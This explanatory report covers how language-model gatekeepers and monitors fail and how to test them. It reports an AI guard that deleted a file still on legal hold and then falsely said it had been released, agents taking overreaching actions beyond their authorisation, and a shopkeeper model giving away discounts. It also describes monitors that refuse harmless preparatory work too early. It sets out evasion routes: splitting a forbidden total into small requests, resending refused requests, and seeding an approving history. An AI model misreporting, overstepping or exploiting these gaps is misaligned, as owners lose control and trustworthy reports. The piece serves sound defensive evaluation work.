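The guard seems to copy its own earlier decision. It skipped the forbidden item more often when the researchers edited its history to show that it had skipped the look-alike, and it asked the user more often when they changed the earlier approval to a question. All seven models in the main version of this test followed both edits, although the history still contained the note that lifted the look-alike's restriction.

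Language models often repeat themselves, so to test whether this explained the result, the researchers also made the edit at an ordinary item. This had only about a fifth as much effect on how often the guard skipped the forbidden item. The guard was mostly copying its decision about a similar case.

It hadn't overlooked the restriction, either. In two models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity perfectly distinguished the forbidden item from an ordinary one. But the classifier also labeled the look-alike restricted, so it was detecting the legal-hold tag rather than whether the hold still applied. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models that wrongly released the item wrote "ALLOWED".

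This helps explain why writing each item's status beside it removed most of the effect. Two files may both have a legal-hold tag, with only a short note showing that the legal department has released one of them. The guard has to work out each file's status, but it seems to reuse its last conclusion. With the status written down, the guard doesn't have to work it out. In tests that compared the two fixes, restating the general rule helped less, because the guard's mistake was in applying the rule to the item.

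Tian and colleagues point out that a written status gives the guard the answer, and a system with reliable access to the status could block the action without a model. Similarly, for the market-report firm, writing "total after this payment: $2,250; limit: $2,000" beside the fifth request would help a language model, but ordinary code could use those numbers to refuse the payment.

The guards' summaries were also unreliable. One guard deleted a file that was still on hold and then reported that the legal department had released it. An owner who relied on that summary would see nothing wrong, which is another reason to take the record from the tools instead of the gatekeeper's account.

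### Training the guard

The researchers' remedy, paired decision distillation, trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models. Each training queue contained a look-alike and a forbidden item, and each had a matching queue in which someone had also lifted the restriction on the forbidden item. The student learned from four of the teacher's decisions per queue, including those on the look-alike and the forbidden item. The training added a small, removable set of weights and left the student's original weights unchanged.

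The researchers trained 11 guards this way. On new queues, each guard had no violation in at least 99.9 per cent of runs after a look-alike. All 11 still approved the look-alike at least as often as before, so they didn't achieve this by refusing everything.

When the researchers left the paired, approved look-alikes out of the training queues, training reduced the share of runs without a violation from 81.8 to 42.1 per cent for a model called granite-4.2-8B. Even with the full method, the benefits didn't carry over to new kinds of task in two of the student models, so an owner should test a trained guard on the tasks it will handle.

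An owner who can't retrain the gatekeeper can have the same model judge each approval again without the history. The second check removed most of the effect in six of seven models, but it required an extra model call for each approval and made the gatekeepers ask the user more often.

Removing the history makes cumulative violations harder to detect, because the gatekeeper needs to know what it has already granted. A reasonable compromise is to give the second check the running total and the origin of each file, but not the gatekeeper's earlier decisions and explanations.

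### Asking again

A requester can also benefit from repeating a refused request. If the gatekeeper has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving the request each time, the chance of at least one approval passes 50 per cent on the fourteenth try and reaches 95 per cent after 60 tries.

This calculation assumes that every forbidden request has the same chance of approval. Suppose the gatekeeper approves half of them 10 per cent of the time and never approves the others. The average is still 5 per cent, but the average chance that a request is approved at least once in 14 tries is only 39 per cent. In this case, someone who relied on the average alone would overestimate the overall risk from repetition and miss that half of the requests are much more dangerous than average.

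Tian and colleagues therefore measured the risk directly by sending the same request ten times, each time in a new session. Nemotron approved the forbidden request at least once in 18 per cent of cases with no look-alike in the queue, and in 75 per cent with one. The requester only had to repeat the request, so a non-malicious program that automatically resends failed requests could have the same effect.

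### Do larger models follow precedent?

Models larger than these 13 small guards may behave differently. Some evidence comes from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models decide refund, warranty and claim requests chosen to be close calls. The models had a written policy, based on those of companies such as Airbnb and eBay, and three similar past cases.

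In one test, the researchers changed only the recorded decisions on past cases, from "deny" to "approve". In another, they left out the decisions and replaced past cases that deserved denial with ones that deserved approval. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the approval rate for the new request in six of the models, with one figure for each of the two sets of past cases used.

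| Model | Recorded decisions changed to "approve" | Stronger past cases, with no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28, +31 | −22, −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11, +23 | −27, −31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No clear effect | −19, −41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23, +36 | −20, −30 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No clear effect | −13, −25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No clear effect, −8 | −27, −41 |

The largest Claude and GPT models didn't follow the recorded decisions, but all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases shown alongside them were stronger. The seventh model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did the same in one example, where a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. It approved the refund when the past cases were weak, but dismissed the complaint as a minor inconvenience when they included a flat with no running water.

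A request may look reasonable to a gatekeeper only because the last one was outrageous. People do something similar when they agree to a small favour after refusing a large one.

Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 39 to 22 points.

These results don't show how Opus or Sol would do on Tian and colleagues' queues, because the past decisions came from a database instead of the model's own history, and the policy often didn't settle the requests. A $2,000 limit leaves much less room for past decisions to influence the model.

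### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, is a widely used gatekeeper. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without review. A model reviews most other actions, such as running commands, in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

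Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all false refusals but lets more harmful actions through. The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

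If each harmless action has a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly refused and errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 such actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false refusal. But a refusal doesn't end the task. The agent learns why the check blocked the action and can try a safer way.

Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning from the model's input so that the agent couldn't persuade the model to approve something it shouldn't, and removed tool results because they might contain planted instructions. As a result, the model sometimes lacks evidence. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the model can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

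In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one, or read "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Tian and colleagues' guards behaved similarly, but in Anthropic's cases the earlier approval came from the user. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

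Auto mode calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the session if nobody is there. This limits how many times an agent can retry a forbidden action, but an attempt could still be approved before the limit is reached. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of approval, at least one of the first three would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The rule also counts only refusals, so a series of approved actions that add up to harm would never trigger it.

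Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the system, and strengthened it by giving the model more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate on these artificial attacks had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in real use, so these figures don't show an improvement on the earlier 17 per cent.

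### Why did an independent test find 81 per cent?

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that Claude Code's auto mode missed 81 per cent of overreaching actions, allowing 115 of 142 (Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). They wrote 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old code branches or restarting services. Each request had a clear purpose but left something open, such as exactly which items the agent could touch.

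Part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the model. About 37 per cent of actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the model. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. But the model still missed 70 per cent of the overreaching actions that did reach it.

The cases were also very different. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already noticed each one. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests to be ambiguous. They think the two results measure different workloads and don't contradict each other.

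The largest cause was probably that some of the benchmark's rules were never stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, and recorded 143 overreaching actions. Of these, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. For example, the benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or its gatekeeper this.

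The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had each product's gatekeeper judge the same actions again.

| Gatekeeper | Overreaching actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

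Both kinds of error fell, which is hard to achieve by making a gatekeeper stricter. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an overreaching action in 384 runs.

Some gatekeepers also needed more evidence. In a separate comparison with nine models, the gatekeepers missed 60 per cent of forbidden job cancellations even when they knew the rule, because the command contained only a job number. When they could also see the earlier tool results, which showed whose job it was, they missed 4 per cent.

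In one run with the added sentence, Codex's gatekeeper rated 30 overreaching actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because the action seemed small or reversible. An agent could break an owner's rule many times in this way without any step seeming serious enough to refuse.

### A shop that gave discounts one at a time

Anthropic's office shop is a less controlled example with real customers. Before the shop had a CEO agent, its shopkeeper was an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, and others then used those discounts to argue for lower prices than they had been quoted. The shopkeeper also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube.

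The shop offered employees 25 per cent off, but about 99 per cent of its customers were employees, so it was cutting almost every price by a quarter. If an item cost the shop $8 and normally sold for $10, each discounted sale lost 50 cents. When an employee questioned the discount, the shopkeeper announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Discounts weren't the shop's only problem. Its sharpest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost.

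The CEO agent granted eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It refused over 100, so it must have granted more than 800. Anthropic suggests that the CEO agent shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model, which is a reason to be careful about using one model as both requester and gatekeeper.

Making the shopkeeper follow a procedure for checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have worked better. But Anthropic changed several things at once and had no comparison shop, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

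### Asking for the same total in two ways

To test whether a gatekeeper grants in parts what it would refuse as a whole, a tester has to request the same total both ways. At the market-report firm, the tester could request $3,600 for the unverified supplier as a single payment in one run and as eight payments of $450 in another. The gatekeeper should know the $2,000 limit in both runs, since otherwise the test may only show that it didn't know the rule.

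If the gatekeeper approves the single payment, it isn't applying the limit at all. If it refuses the single payment but approves all eight parts, the payment got through because it was split.

The test also needs an equally long series of legitimate requests, such as eight payments of $450 to a verified supplier with no limit. A gatekeeper that refuses everything after the fourth request would score perfectly on the split payments but wrongly refuse the last four legitimate ones.

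Kurady and colleagues give two conditions for checking the test cases. Every step must be acceptable on its own, and no single step may be enough to break the rule. A payment of $2,500 in the middle of the series would test whether the gatekeeper notices one large amount, not whether it can judge how the requests add up.

The tester should then change one feature of the series at a time:

- **Order.** The shared-folder example needs three permissions: to read customer records, to write to the folder and to add the analyst. They can come in six orders, and the gatekeeper should refuse whichever comes last. A gatekeeper that simply distrusts outsiders would refuse at the right moment in only two of the six.
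- **Spacing.** The payments could come one after another, with unrelated requests between them, or in separate sessions. The firm's limit doesn't reset, so the right answer stays the same. A gatekeeper that fails only across sessions probably needs a better record more than better judgement.
- **Number of requesters.** One agent could make all eight requests, or they could come from several agents in two departments. The limit applies to the supplier, so this shouldn't matter either.

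Another version of the test should show the running total beside each request. If the gatekeeper answers correctly only when it sees the total, it can apply the limit but can't keep count, and the owner can leave the counting to a program.

### When should the refusal come?

A gatekeeper can refuse too early as well as too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) offers a way to measure both errors, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some contain a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking requests, and others are harmless counterparts.

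Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the action that achieves the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if it first raises the alarm inside the window, because an alarm before it is too early to justify and one after it is too late to help. In one transcript, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and closes at message 68, when it sends stolen passwords to the attacker.

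The researchers set each monitor to raise a false alarm on at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts. The table shows how three of the monitors, all using the same model, performed on the split-up tasks.

| What the monitor did | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flagged inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
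| Picked out relevant passages, then judged those | 93.2% | 49.5% |

These monitors look almost equally good by the usual measure. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A gatekeeper that behaved like this would refuse a lot of useful work.

The researchers also wrote versions in which the agent refused the harmful request. When it refused at the moment the window would have opened, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these versions with most models, partly because they reacted to the topic rather than to what the agent did.

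The exact boundaries of a window are uncertain. In the split-up tasks, models chose where the window opened, and when two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked the same message only 67.5 per cent of the time. A payment limit doesn't have this problem, because you can find the request that would exceed it by adding up the amounts.

The measure needs a small change for gatekeepers. Pramod and colleagues look only at the first alarm because they assume it stops the agent. A gatekeeper's refusal usually stops only one request, and the requester can make another. The test should therefore continue after the first refusal and count what the gatekeeper grants later. It should record warnings to the owner separately from refusals, because a warning after the third payment is useful even though a refusal then would be premature.

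### A scoring example

Suppose we test four gatekeepers on the single request for $3,600, the eight payments of $450 and the honest series. All four refuse the single request, so a test with only that request would give them all the same score.

In the split series, the gatekeeper should grant four payments, totaling $1,800, to the unverified supplier. It should also grant eight payments to the verified supplier, for a total of 12 across both series.

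| Gatekeeper | Paid to the unverified supplier | Over the limit | First refusal | Useful payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each payment alone | $3,600 | $1,600 | Never | 0 of 12 |
| Refuses everything after two requests | $900 | $0 | Third request, two too early | 8 of 12 |
| Keeps a total, but gives in once when asked again | $2,250 | $250 | Fifth request, on time | 0 of 12 |
| Keeps a total and holds to it | $1,800 | $0 | Fifth request, on time | 0 of 12 |

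Each column shows a fault that another does not. The gatekeeper that gives in has perfect timing, and only the total shows that it exceeded the limit. The gatekeeper that stops after two requests never exceeds the limit but blocks most of the useful work.

An owner who wants a single score has to decide how much each error costs. If a dollar over the limit counts as $1 and a refused useful payment as $100, the four gatekeepers cost $1,600, $800, $250 and nothing. If a refused payment counts as $250, the gatekeeper that stops after two requests costs $2,000 and scores worse than the one that never adds anything up. Publishing overspending and refused payments separately lets each owner set these costs.

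Testers should also check why an agent refuses. *SudoBench* (2026) uses pairs of scenarios, one in which an agent should act and one in which it should refuse. When a model classified 500 of the refusals, about 72 per cent were clearly about authorisation, 10 per cent were for unrelated reasons, and the rest were unclear. An agent that refuses for an unrelated reason passes the test without having judged authorisation, and may not refuse the next time.

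### How many runs are enough?

Gatekeepers can give different answers to the same request, so tests need to run each case more than once. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Code's gatekeeper judged the same 24 overreaching actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A perfect score on a small test can also be misleading. If a gatekeeper makes no mistakes in 60 independent runs, its true error rate could still be about 5 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a requester with 14 tries would probably succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that such a requester has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 820 runs without a mistake. It is also better to test repeated requests directly, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others.

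### What existing tests leave out

Several existing tests have parts of this design, but none of those in the table compares the same total whole and split.

| Test | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' queues | Changes one earlier request at a time, varies spacing and repeats requests | The forbidden item is forbidden on its own, so nothing adds up |
| Ji and colleagues' 128 requests | Mixes permitted and forbidden targets | Judges each action separately |
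| *SudoBench* | Pairs a case to allow with a case to refuse | Uses pairs instead of series |
| Pramod and colleagues' transcripts | Has split-up tasks, harmless counterparts and a measure of timing | Doesn't measure how much the agent obtained |
| Hossain and colleagues' workflows | Has cumulative violations with matching harmless tasks | Doesn't measure how far a total exceeds a limit |
| Anthropic's shop | Has real money and months of requests | Has no controlled comparison |

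An owner could build much of the missing test from its own records. Half of the test can be past series of legitimate payments. The other half can be large requests that the owner refused, split into parts the same size as the legitimate payments. The test should use the same model, settings and records as the real gatekeeper, because Tian and colleagues found that the effect of an earlier approval varied with how the model was run.
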